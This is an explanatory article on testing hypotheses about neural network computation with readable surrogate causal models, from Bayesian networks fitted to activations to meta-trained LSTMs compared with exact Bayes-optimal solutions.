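# Using interpretable surrogate causal models to test hypotheses about neural network computation

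## Testing an explanation of a network with a second, readable model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers in that calculation, often billions of them, but doesn't produce a description of the resulting method. Researchers who want to know how a network solves a task therefore have to guess, and then test the guess. One way to make a guess testable is to write it as a surrogate model, a second model small enough to read, with a handful of named variables and rules for how each depends on the others. If the network solves the task in the way the surrogate describes, then the network's outputs, internal numbers and responses to deliberate changes should match what researchers can work out from the surrogate by hand.

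The surrogate models come from causal inference. Most are Bayesian networks or structural causal models, types of model that predate the neural networks they now help explain.

### What happens inside the network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while turning a given input into an output. Many of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is usually used for next-token prediction, which means it outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far.

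At each position in the row a transformer carries along a vector, the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing knowledge in transformers, describes the stream as a shared representation that every block reads from and writes back into. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, give the rule for one layer, leaving out a rescaling step:

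$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its output. Attn is the attention step, which moves information between positions, and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the vector for the input token plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Later layers get all their input from the stream, so if a transformer keeps a running estimate of something, the stream is the obvious place to look for it.

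Training lowers the network's average loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. No predictor can have a lower average loss than the Bayes-optimal predictor, which applies Bayes' rule exactly under the distribution that the data come from. The gap between a network's average loss and that minimum is the KL divergence. For a true distribution P and a network's distribution Q it is

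$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

and it is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. (It also changes if P and Q trade places, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.) This is why a Bayesian surrogate is a sensible first guess about a well-trained predictor: training pushes the outputs toward the Bayesian answer. The loss puts no direct constraint on how the network gets there.

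### A hidden cause with two effects

Suppose a variable X is + or − with equal probability. X has two effects, Y and Z, which each agree with X with probability 0.8 and are independent given X. X is a latent variable, meaning that it isn't observed and has to be inferred. For example, X could be an infection, and Y and Z two tests for it that are each right 80% of the time.

A Bayesian network is a compact way to write this down. It is a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are random variables, and each node has a probability table given its parents, meaning the nodes with arrows into it. The graph here is Y ← X → Z. The table for X holds the single number 0.5. The table for Y gives + a probability of 0.8 when X is + and 0.2 when X is −, and the table for Z is the same. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any full combination:

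$$P(x, y, z) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid x)$$

All three variables are positive with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that X is positive and only Y disagrees with it is 0.08, and the same is true for Z. The probability that X is positive and both disagree is 0.02. The four cases with X negative have the same probabilities.

The other probabilities come from adding up the probabilities of individual cases. Suppose Y is positive and Z is unknown. The cases with X = + and Y = + sum to 0.40, and those with X = − and Y = + sum to 0.10, so the belief in X = + rises from 0.5 to 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. This updated probability is the posterior. If Z is also positive, the probabilities for X = + and X = − are 0.32 and 0.02, and the belief in X = + rises to 16/17, or about 0.94. If Z is negative, both are 0.08, and the belief returns to 0.5.

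The same arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds 0, and 0.8 has log-odds log 4, about 1.39. Each positive effect adds 1.39 and each negative one subtracts it. Two positives give 2.77, which is a probability of 16/17, as before. Bayes' rule therefore reduces to counting positive and negative effects, which takes only addition, an operation a residual stream already performs.

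A next-token predictor may never have to state the value of X, only to predict Z after seeing Y. If Y is positive, Z is positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. More generally, if the predictor assigns probability b to X = +, it should assign probability 0.2 + 0.6b to the next effect being positive. Y affects the prediction of Z only through b, and much of the later testing relies on this.

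The example also shows that a network can have a small KL divergence and still be plainly wrong about the task. A network that output 0.8 where the right answer is 0.68, as if Z were X, would have an average loss of 0.667 instead of the optimal 0.627 (using natural logarithms), a divergence of 0.040. A network that ignored Y and output 0.5 would have a divergence of 0.066. A divergence of a few hundredths is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the divergences that the obvious wrong answers would produce.

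### Seeing an effect and setting it

So far everything has concerned observation. To say what happens when somebody reaches in and sets a variable, one needs a structural causal model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it as a sequence of assignments that generates a joint distribution from independent noise variables. With + written as 1 and − as −1, the example becomes three lines:

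$$X := U \qquad Y := X \cdot N \qquad Z := X \cdot M$$

U is a fair coin with sides 1 and −1, while N and M are each 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The intervention do(Y = +) replaces the line for Y with Y := 1 and leaves the other lines unchanged. X still equals a fair coin, so the belief in X = + remains 0.5, and Z is positive with probability 0.5 rather than 0.68. In the infection example, this is like a clerk stamping "positive" on the form without running the test, which doesn't make anyone sicker.

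*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference between observing a variable and setting it with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who turns it on can infer neither. In the formula, turning the sprinkler on removes its own factor from the product of tables. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that the two operations differ in the extreme case where two effects copy their shared cause exactly. In that case, observing one effect at 1 makes the other certain, while setting it to 1 leaves the other at its prior probability.

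By contrast, setting X has the same effect as observing it. X has no causes in the graph, so do(X = +) removes no edges, and each effect is positive with probability 0.8 whether we observe X = + or set it.

Reversing one arrow gives the chain Y → X → Z. If Y is now the fair coin, X agrees with Y with probability 0.8, and Z agrees with X with probability 0.8, then the eight joint probabilities are the same as before. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainable AI as a causal problem, uses these two structures, common cause and chain, to show that associations alone do not determine the causal structure. No number of observations could distinguish the two here, but an intervention does so immediately.

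| Situation | Belief in X = + | Log-odds | Chance that Z is + |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing observed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y = + observed | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| Y = + and Z = + observed | 16/17 | 2.77 | already seen |
| Y = + and Z = − observed | 0.5 | 0 | already seen |
| do(Y = +), if X causes Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| do(Y = +), if Y causes X | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.68 |

Common sense is enough to pick the right graph for infections and tests, but it helps very little with the inside of a neural network. Experiments on a network, though, are far easier than those epidemiologists can run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can intervene on a network at any point, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment perfectly.

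### Surrogate, map, check

Testing a surrogate requires the surrogate itself, a map and a check. The surrogate consists of a graph and its numbers. The researcher may know the numbers from building the training data, or may have to fit them to the network. The map is a function that specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable. In the example, the map might pick out one direction in the residual stream after a certain layer and treat the stream's projection onto that direction as the log-odds of X. The check compares the surrogate's predictions with what the network does.

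Many surrogates have no map to the network's internals because they aren't meant to describe a mechanism. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, discusses decision trees and rule lists that imitate an opaque model f. The aim is a simpler model M with M(x) ≈ f(x). Páez calls these surrogates models of models and says explicitly that they carry no information about the algorithm inside f. Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, also treat the network as a black box. They fit a flexible statistical model to the predictions of whole families of networks rather than to the true data. The fitted model reproduced the networks' known tendency to learn the low frequencies in a signal before the high ones. Such surrogates are useful, but they support a smaller claim than surrogates that map to a network's internals.

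He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes, which steps and representations it uses, and what hardware it runs on. Their example is a cash register, which computes sums. It might add in decimal, carrying the tens, or in some other notation, and it might be mechanical or electronic. A surrogate that always gives the same total is right about the first level but leaves the other two open. The paper places Bayesian models of cognition mainly at the first level, and the same caution applies to Bayesian surrogates of networks. The problem itself determines that the correct belief after one positive effect is 0.8, but whether a given network holds such a belief anywhere is a separate question.

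Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own activations, layer by layer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the stronger standard in causal terms. The high-level causal model is a hypothesis about the algorithm the network implements, and it is evidence for the hypothesis if the model and the network respond alike to matching interventions.

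Two imaginary networks show how the three kinds of checks differ. Both networks correctly answer every question about the example, whether the question is about X or the later effect.

One of them, the counter, stores a single number s, the number of positive effects so far minus the number of negative ones. It multiplies s by 1.39 to get the log-odds of X, then uses those log-odds to forecast the next effect. The other, a lookup network, stores the full history of effects. Each of the two effects can be unseen, positive or negative, so there are nine possible histories. The network records the history in two separate places, and uses one record to look up an answer about X in a stored list and the other to look up an answer about the remaining effect in a second list.

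The easiest check compares only outputs. Here both networks pass with a KL divergence of zero, so the common-cause surrogate looks like an equally good account of either. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical behaviour may implement radically different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut.

The next check is to decode the surrogate's variable from the network's activations with a probe, a small and usually linear classifier or regression. The probe finds s in the counter. It also finds s without error in the lookup network, because the history determines s and a weighted sum over nine history markers is enough to compute it. But the lookup network never uses that information as a count. Decoding does rule out some hypotheses, since a network whose activations held no trace of the belief could hardly be using it. But as Barez and colleagues note, a plain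 probe can only identify what information can be decoded from the activations.

The last kind of check changes something and watches what follows. After Y = +, overwrite s with −1, as though Y had been negative. According to the surrogate the belief in X = + should drop from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance that Z is positive should drop from 0.68 to 0.32, both together, since one belief feeds both answers. The counter does this. In the lookup network, suppose the probe has led the researcher to the record behind the answers about X. Overwriting that record moves the answer about X to 0.2 and leaves the forecast for Z at 0.68. The surrogate has failed. (A map that covered both records at once would have let it pass, so it matters a good deal how the researcher chooses the map.)

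Researchers often take the replacement value from a run of the same network on a different input rather than from a formula. This is called an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general theory. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) instead shifted the belief by set amounts in transformers trained on data with this same common-cause graph.

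Evidence from interventions also varies in strength. Barez and colleagues consider an intervention that changes the behaviour in question much weaker evidence than a precise identification of the mechanism. An intervention supports a surrogate more strongly when the surrogate predicted the exact numerical result in advance, on outputs that nobody used to build the map.

### Causes in the data and causes in the network

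A Bayesian network can describe either the process that produced the training data or the computation inside the trained network. The notation is the same for both, and people often confuse the two.

In the process that generates the example's data, X causes Y. When a transformer reads the token for Y and then forecasts Z, the token changes the activations, which then encode a belief about X, and that belief determines the forecast. The network's own causal graph therefore runs from Y to the belief to the forecast. This is the chain from the last row of the table, even if the data came from the common-cause graph. If a researcher enters Y = + without regard to X, this is do(Y = +) in the data process, and the correct belief about X is 0.5. A network trained only to predict observations will treat the token as evidence and arrive at 0.8. This is correct for its task and doesn't show that the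 data came from a chain, because the researcher intervened on the network and so revealed the network's causal graph rather than that of the data process.

Mohammadpour and Franke call the two kinds "within-model causality" and "behind-data causality". They argue that some earlier experiments could not distinguish them. In two studies they discuss, by Rohekar and colleagues and by Nichani and colleagues, each token depended only on a token a fixed number of places earlier. The best way to predict the next token was therefore to attend to the token that caused it, so the attention pattern matched the causal graph of the data by design. Mohammadpour and Franke gave their own transformers the tokens for X, Y and Z in shuffled order, so a token's position no longer indicated its causal role.

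The same confusion occurs with models other than transformers. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) discusses a model that decides on loan applications. An explanation such as "with a higher income the model would have approved this loan" is true of the model by definition, but it does not imply that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly reliable network with a perfectly faithful explanation might not reach its answers in the way the world produces its outcomes. Reliability measures how well the network's predictions match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network. Neither measure uses the structure of the world as an input. Oh and Jin allow that an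 explained network can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that independent theory or experiments support them.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that linear surrogates in regression tasks could closely match a network's predictions but still miss the part of the signal that made the network better than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on it.

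In experiments with artificial data, the researcher wrote the process that generates the data, so they know its causal graph. That graph is a reasonable source of hypotheses for the surrogate, since a network that predicts well must respond to the dependencies in its data. But it is one of several guesses about what the network computes internally, so the researcher still has to map it onto the network and check it.

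## Bayesian networks fitted to a network's activations, since 2018

When the training data are photographs, nobody has written down the process that generated them, so the surrogate's graph can't be taken from it. One alternative is to build the surrogate from the network's own activations. The researcher compresses each layer into a few variables, draws arrows from each layer's variables to those of the next, and estimates the probability tables from the network's activations on many inputs.

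### Concepts in an image classifier

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, fitted Bayesian networks to the activations of convolutional networks. These are image classifiers whose layers produce stacks of "feature images", grids of numbers that show where in the picture some pattern occurs. They point out that a network is already a causal model of itself, with its neurons as the variables. But being told that a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian doesn't help much, so they wanted variables more like heads and legs.

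To get them they trained autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder $c$, which squeezes the activations $a$ of one layer into a smaller code, and a decoder $d$, which rebuilds the activations from the code. If $r$ stands for the rest of the classifier after that layer, the two main losses are

$$L_{\text{shallow}} = |d(c(a)) - a|_1 \qquad L_{\text{deep}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(r(a)\,\|\,r(d(c(a)))\big)$$

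The shallow loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the deep loss penalises changes in the final classification. Harradon and colleagues gave the deep loss much more weight, so the code could drop details that don't affect the classification. They added penalties to make the codes sparse and spatially smooth, hoping people would find them easier to read. They set the loss weights by inspecting the results and adjusting by factors of ten until the output "seemed reasonable". They trained three or four autoencoders per network, starting with the shallowest layer, and left each one in place while training the next.

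Each feature image in a code counts as one concept. The authors intervened on concepts instead of raw activations because the activations in a layer are correlated in complicated ways, and overwriting a few of them can produce a combination that no image could cause. They expected the decoder to turn an altered code back into plausible activations. They ran many images through the classifier, independently set each concept to zero with probability 0.1, and recorded the downstream effects. They averaged each feature image to a single number, sorted the numbers into two bins, and fitted a Bayesian network in which each layer's concepts depend only on those in the previous layer.

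The fitted network gives each concept a score for its influence on the classification. For a concept value $x_i$ and an output $x_j$,

$$\text{Effect}(x_i \to x_j) = P(x_j \mid do(x_i), Z') - P(x_j \mid Z')$$

where $do(x_i)$ sets the concept from outside and $Z'$ is whatever evidence is not downstream of it. The score is the average effect over the concept's possible values, weighted by how probable each value is given all the evidence, including the output.

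A concept's score is smaller than the effect of switching the concept from off to on. Suppose a concept is on in half of all images, and the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.3 when it is off, so 0.6 overall. Forcing the concept on raises the overall probability by 0.3, and forcing it off lowers it by 0.3. If the only evidence is that the classifier did output "pedestrian", the concept was on with probability 0.75, and the score is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15, whereas switching the concept from off to on changes the probability by 0.6.

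The experiments covered three pairs of network and dataset: VGG19, a standard 19-layer classifier, on photographs of birds; the similar 16-layer VGG16 on the Inria pedestrian photographs; and a small six-layer network on the same pedestrians. Concepts were interpreted by examining the images whose feature images were most alike. On the birds, one concept picked out heads and another tracked body colour. For VGG16, the paper lists scores for 14 concepts, the highest being 0.175. A concept that appeared to trace a person's outline came second with 0.097, and one that appeared to pick out feet came last with 0.0007. The paper suggests from this low score that visible feet may not matter much to the classification.

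All of these scores are computed from the fitted Bayesian network. Harradon and colleagues do not report checking them by zeroing the outline concept in the classifier on new images and comparing the resulting change with the predicted one. Their graph also has an arrow from the image's true label to the shallowest concepts. This arrow represents the process that produced the photographs, while all the others describe the classifier.

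### Layers cut into intervals

*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) replaced the autoencoders with standard statistical methods and left out the interventions. Its example is a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with about 98% accuracy. The network's first layer outputs 5,408 numbers, the next 42, and the last gives a probability for each of the ten digits.

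They first run the training images through the network and record each layer's values. Then they reduce each layer to a few hidden features, usually with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recorded values vary most. Each feature is still a continuous number, so they cut its range into intervals, either of equal width or with equal numbers of images in each. They can also add an interval at either end for values that no training image produced. Each feature becomes a node, and every feature in one layer gets an arrow to every feature in the next. If $f_{i,j}$ is the interval of feature $j$ in layer $i$, and $F_i$ stands for all the intervals in layer $i$, the joint probability is

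$$P(F_1, \dots, F_K) = \prod_j P(f_{1,j}) \; \prod_{i=2}^{K} \prod_j P(f_{i,j} \mid F_{i-1})$$

Filling in the tables is a matter of counting. Take just two features, A in one layer and B in the next, each cut into "low" and "high", and suppose 1,000 images give these (made-up) counts:

| | B low | B high | Total | P(B high, given A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low | 540 | 60 | 600 | 0.1 |
| A high | 80 | 320 | 400 | 0.8 |

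The table for A holds 0.4, the share of images with A high. The last column is the table for B. A forward query starts from A. If A is high, B is high with probability 0.8. A backward query starts from B. Of the 380 images with B high, 320 have A high, so the probability that A is high is 320/380, or about 0.84. In a full-sized version, one could ask which digit becomes likely once a certain early feature is high, or which early features are typical of a 7. Berthier and colleagues call forward queries causal reasoning and backward queries evidential reasoning, but both condition on something observed.

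The tables grow quickly. If each layer has three features, each divided into ten intervals, the table for a feature in the next layer needs 10³ = 1,000 rows, one for each combination. With 20,000 images, each row has an average of 20 images from which to estimate ten probabilities.

Berthier and colleagues mostly used their Bayesian network to look for gaps in test sets. Their program picks an interval of a feature's values that the test images rarely reach, then computes the smallest change to an existing image that should move the feature into that interval. In 360 runs of up to 100 steps, between 10% and 60% of the steps produced a new test image. The digit reader misclassified some of the new images, mostly in runs that used the extra end intervals. The program often missed its target interval, which Berthier and colleagues attribute to approximations in the feature extraction. None of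 these experiments compares the answers to forward queries with the effect of changing a feature inside the network.

### Two features that respond to the same stroke

Suppose A is high exactly when the image has a horizontal bar at the top, as many 5s and 7s do. B also responds to the bar, but through first-layer neurons that A does not include. B is high in 320 of the 400 images with the bar and in 60 of the 600 without it, matching the counts in the table.

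If A is forced low on every image while the network runs, the share of images with B high should drop from 0.38 to 0.1 according to the fitted graph, which has an arrow from A to B. In the network the share stays at 0.38, because A has no influence on B. Counting more images would not have revealed the error, since a common cause fits the table equally well. The mistake is easy to make here because two or three features stand in for 5,408 numbers, so the surrogate omits much of what the first layer passes on.

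*Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, illustrates the confusion. The researchers took one feature at a time, moved its recorded interval up or down by one for each image, refitted the tables and measured how much they changed. Shifting one second-layer feature changed the tables of both third-layer features, with mean squared differences of about 0.011 and 0.008. Shifting a first-layer feature changed the second layer's tables but left the third layer's unchanged, which the researchers call surprising. This happened because they altered the records after the network had finished running. The third layer's tables depend only on the records for layers two and three, which were the same as before. If they had changed the first layer while the network was running, the change could have reached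 the third layer.

The fitted tables work better for detecting images altered to fool the network. Alshareef and colleagues fitted them to 20,000 training images, then compared the probabilities they assigned to 10,000 ordinary test images and 10,000 altered ones. They tested six attacks on two classifiers, one for digits and one for small colour photographs. The probabilities shifted measurably under every attack except, in some settings, those of Carlini and Wagner. Detection only requires recognising unusual combinations of features, so the direction of the arrows doesn't matter.

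The random zeroing used by Harradon and colleagues can in principle distinguish the two graphs. Zeroing A on a random tenth of the images makes A low in about 40 images with the bar, and B stays high in about 32 of them. Those 40 images alone would show that A has no effect on B. But pooling them with the 600 images where A was already low only raises the estimated probability that B is high when A is low from 0.1 to 92/640, or 0.14, so the false arrow remains. Pooling does no harm if the surrogate contains another variable that carries information about the bar to B. The autoencoders should provide one, because they preserve nearly everything that matters for the classification, though averaging each feature image into one of two bins then discards much of that information.

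### Where the readability comes from

Even if every arrow in a Bayesian network is correct, someone still has to say what the variables mean. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that almost all of a Bayesian network's apparent clarity comes from these labels. The textbook graph in which the season affects the rain and the sprinkler, and both of those affect the pavement, looks easy to understand. If the labels were replaced with random strings, the model would give the same answers, but nobody could tell what it represented. Wentworth says that working out what an unlabelled node corresponds to in the world is basically the same problem as doing so for a neuron. Labels may even mislead, because a reader who sees "sprinkler" on a node assumes that the node tracks sprinklers.

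The objection applies directly to fitted surrogates. Harradon and colleagues' program produced a variable called "level3_feat28", which people called a feet detector after looking at some pictures. The low score applies to the variable, whatever it detects, so if the variable responds to, say, dark shapes near the bottom of the frame, the score is not evidence about feet.

Commenters on the post thought the title went too far. One said that a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a neural network with 5,000, but that neither is readable when the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another argued that a Bayesian network at least restricts how a system can reach its answers, because the system has to use some inference algorithm that reconciles many local constraints. Participants in the discussion added that finding a neural network carrying out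 a known algorithm for Bayesian inference on some large graph would be a huge step forward, even if the graph itself remained hard to read.

This seems right, and it weakens the objection without removing it. Researchers who knew the algorithm would know which quantities to look for and how each should change when another does, and they could test those predictions without labelling the nodes. Berthier and colleagues' fitted tables record how often one feature is high when another is, but these counts don't specify any algorithm that the network might be running.

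### Probability models without named variables

The names may be unnecessary for some purposes. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) is about behaviour so harmful that it must never happen and so rare that testers may never find an input that triggers it. The proposal is to add a detector to the end of the network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The distribution of the activations is then modelled layer by layer, from the inputs to the detector, to estimate the probability that the detector outputs 1.

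In the simplest version each layer gets a Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions, described by a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If $f_i$ is the step from layer $i$ to the next, then

$$\mu_{i+1} = \mathbb{E}[f_i(x)], \qquad \Sigma_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cov}[f_i(x)], \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

This choice gives the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that $f_i$ produces. Because $f_i$ is the network's own calculation, taken from its weights, the mix-up between A and B can't occur. Errors arise because the output distribution isn't Gaussian. For example, a neuron that receives a standard Gaussian input and replaces negative values with zero, as many networks do, has an output with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. A Gaussian with those values puts about a quarter of its probability below zero, where the output never goes.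 It also puts the probability of an output above 3 at about 4 in a million, when the true figure is 1,350 in a million. An error of this size, a factor of about 300 after one step, is a serious problem for anyone studying rare events.

A second version describes each layer as a sum of features that switch on independently. If a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred, its estimated probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to estimate by sampling. *Analytically Learning VAEs* (2024), the technical note behind this version, describes its applicability as "currently fairly narrow".

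Both versions treat quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the best estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. In this programme, an explanation of a neural network has the same role as the proofs, and researchers can judge it by how much it improves the estimate.

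When the Alignment Research Center made the proposal, it had not beaten importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for that bias. In October 2024, the Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared the approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would output a given token, using the computation of about 65,000 runs. The tokens' true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The better activation method split the final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent, and recombined them into many artificial samples. It did better than plain sampling but worse than both versions of importance sampling. The other activation method fitted a single Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and was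 barely better than always guessing the same number.

According to the *ARC progress update*, the group reorganised its work in 2025 around the narrower goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does. It reached that goal for one class of networks in 2026. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of simple layered networks with random weights, without running them on any input. The method starts from Gaussian approximations and tracks the main deviations from them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because the code was unoptimised. The advantage was larger for rare events.

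Those networks were untrained, however. Training can make particular deviations from the Gaussian shape important, and there is not yet a way to tell which ones the method should track. Even very small trained models remain difficult. For a model with only 432 parameters in its *AlgZoo* collection, the Alignment Research Center would regard matching random sampling as a major breakthrough. The center has also opened the random-network problem to outsiders, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). One entrant, pscamillo, found that the plain Gaussian-per-layer method systematically overestimates the average activations in the last layer (*Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, 2026).

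Instead of simple shapes, *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, trained to generate a language model's activations. The fit improved steadily with more computation. Using the diffusion model when steering, which means changing activations in order to change what the language model writes, made the resulting text more fluent. Harradon and colleagues had similarly hoped that their decoder would keep activations plausible after an intervention. But the diffusion model is itself a large neural network, so it can't serve as a readable surrogate.

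## Matching a network's memory to an exact Bayesian solution, 2020

Berthier and colleagues built their surrogate from a network's own activations, because nobody can write down the correct algorithm for reading handwritten digits. For some simpler tasks, such as predicting the flips of a biased coin, probability theory gives the best possible algorithm. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 14 such tasks and compared the contents of the networks' memory with what the exact solution stores.

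The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state, a vector of numbers, from each step to the next, with learned gates that control how much of the old state survives. Each training episode lasted 20 steps and had its own hidden setting, such as the bias of the coin, drawn from a fixed distribution. The weights don't change during an episode, so a network can predict well only if its state accumulates evidence about the bias. Researchers call this meta-training because the network learns how to learn about a new coin. Earlier theoretical work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues had predicted that a fully trained network would behave like a Bayes-optimal predictor and that its state would track the evidence in the same way.

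### Two machines that read the same coin flips

The network and the exact solution are both state machines. At each step, a state machine combines the new input $x_t$ with its previous state $s_{t-1}$ to produce an output $y_t$ and a new state $s_t$:

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1}) \qquad s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

The network learns $f$ and $g$ through training, while the exact solution derives them from Bayes' rule. If all biases of the coin are equally likely beforehand, the exact solution stores two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. Each head adds 1 to α, each tail adds 1 to β, and the predicted probability of heads is α/(α + β). Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both give α = 3 and β = 2, so the prediction after either sequence is 0.6. The exact solution doesn't store the order of the flips because the order carries no information about the bias. As a result, the more than one million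 possible sequences of 20 flips lead to only 21 different states.

Other tasks have similar rules. For measurements with Gaussian noise of known precision τ, the exact solution stores an estimate $m$ and its precision $p$, and a measurement $x$ updates them to

$$m \leftarrow \frac{pm + \tau x}{p + \tau} \qquad p \leftarrow p + \tau$$

To compare two such machines, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. A machine M simulates a machine N if there is a function φ from N's states to M's states that meets two conditions:

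- **Transitions:** if some inputs take N through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the same inputs take M through $\varphi(s_0), \varphi(s_1), \dots, \varphi(s_T)$.
- **Outputs:** for any state $s$ of N and any input $x$, N's output at $(x, s)$ equals M's output at $(x, \varphi(s))$.

Mikulik and colleagues count two machines as computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. Here the exact solution is the surrogate and φ is the map. This definition is stricter than comparing outputs, because the states have to correspond at every step.

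A toy network shows how simulation can hold in only one direction. Suppose the network stores a single number $s$, which starts at 1 and becomes $s/2 + x$ after each flip, where $x$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Heads-tails-heads takes it to 1.375, tails-heads-heads to 1.625 and heads-heads-tails to 0.875. Every sequence of flips ends at a different number. Suppose also that the output layer has learned the right prediction for each number, including 0.6 for the three numbers above. The network's predictions are then exactly Bayes-optimal.

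One map from this network to the exact solution sends 0.875, 1.375 and 1.625 to the state (3, 2) and treats the other numbers the same way. It meets both conditions, so the exact solution simulates the network. A map in the opposite direction would have to send (3, 2) to a single number. That number would have to be 1.375 to match the network after heads-tails-heads, and 1.625 to match it after tails-heads-heads. No function can do both, so the network does not simulate the exact solution, even though the two always make the same predictions.

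### A learned map and two scores

An LSTM has a continuous state and too many possible histories to list, so Mikulik and colleagues used an approximate version of the definition. They ran both machines on the same sampled inputs, trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to act as φ, and scored it on 500 held-out episodes. State dissimilarity, $D_s$, is the mean squared error between the mapped state and the state the target machine reached. Output dissimilarity, $D_o$, compares the original machine's outputs with those the target machine produces from the mapped states.

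Squared error pulls a map toward averages. In the toy example, the three numbers that correspond to (3, 2) are equally likely, so the best single choice is their mean, 1.29, which no sequence of flips produces. Among three-flip sequences, 1.29 falls between 1.125, which represents tails-tails-heads and a prediction of 0.4, and 1.375, which represents a prediction of 0.6. An output layer that interpolated between the two would give 0.53. The information about order therefore raises the state score directly and can also raise the output score.

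Before fitting φ, the researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the LSTM's state to as many components as the exact solution needs, between two and four. In the trained networks, these components kept 88% to 97% of the variance. The researchers also rescaled them to unit variance, so a map that always guessed the average would have a $D_s$ of about 1. To go from the exact solution to the network, they used a kind of intervention on the network's memory. They set the leading components to the values given by φ and all the others to their averages, then computed the network's output from the resulting state.

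Ten of the tasks were prediction tasks: three with coins, three with three-sided dice, two with exponentially distributed numbers and two with Gaussian ones. The other four were bandits, in which the network repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. For these, the exact solution tracks the evidence on each machine and computes a Gittins index, which combines the machine's expected payout with the value of learning more about it. It then plays the machine with the higher index. The LSTM's state had 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits. Each task had ten training runs.

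### Results in the two directions

The trained networks' outputs were nearly indistinguishable from the exact solution's. When all coin biases were equally likely, the KL divergence summed over an episode fell from 3.18 before training to 0.006 after it. A predictor that always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would score about 2.7. The final divergence was no higher than 0.07 on any prediction task, and on the bandits the networks earned almost exactly as much reward as the optimal player. The ten runs for a task differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

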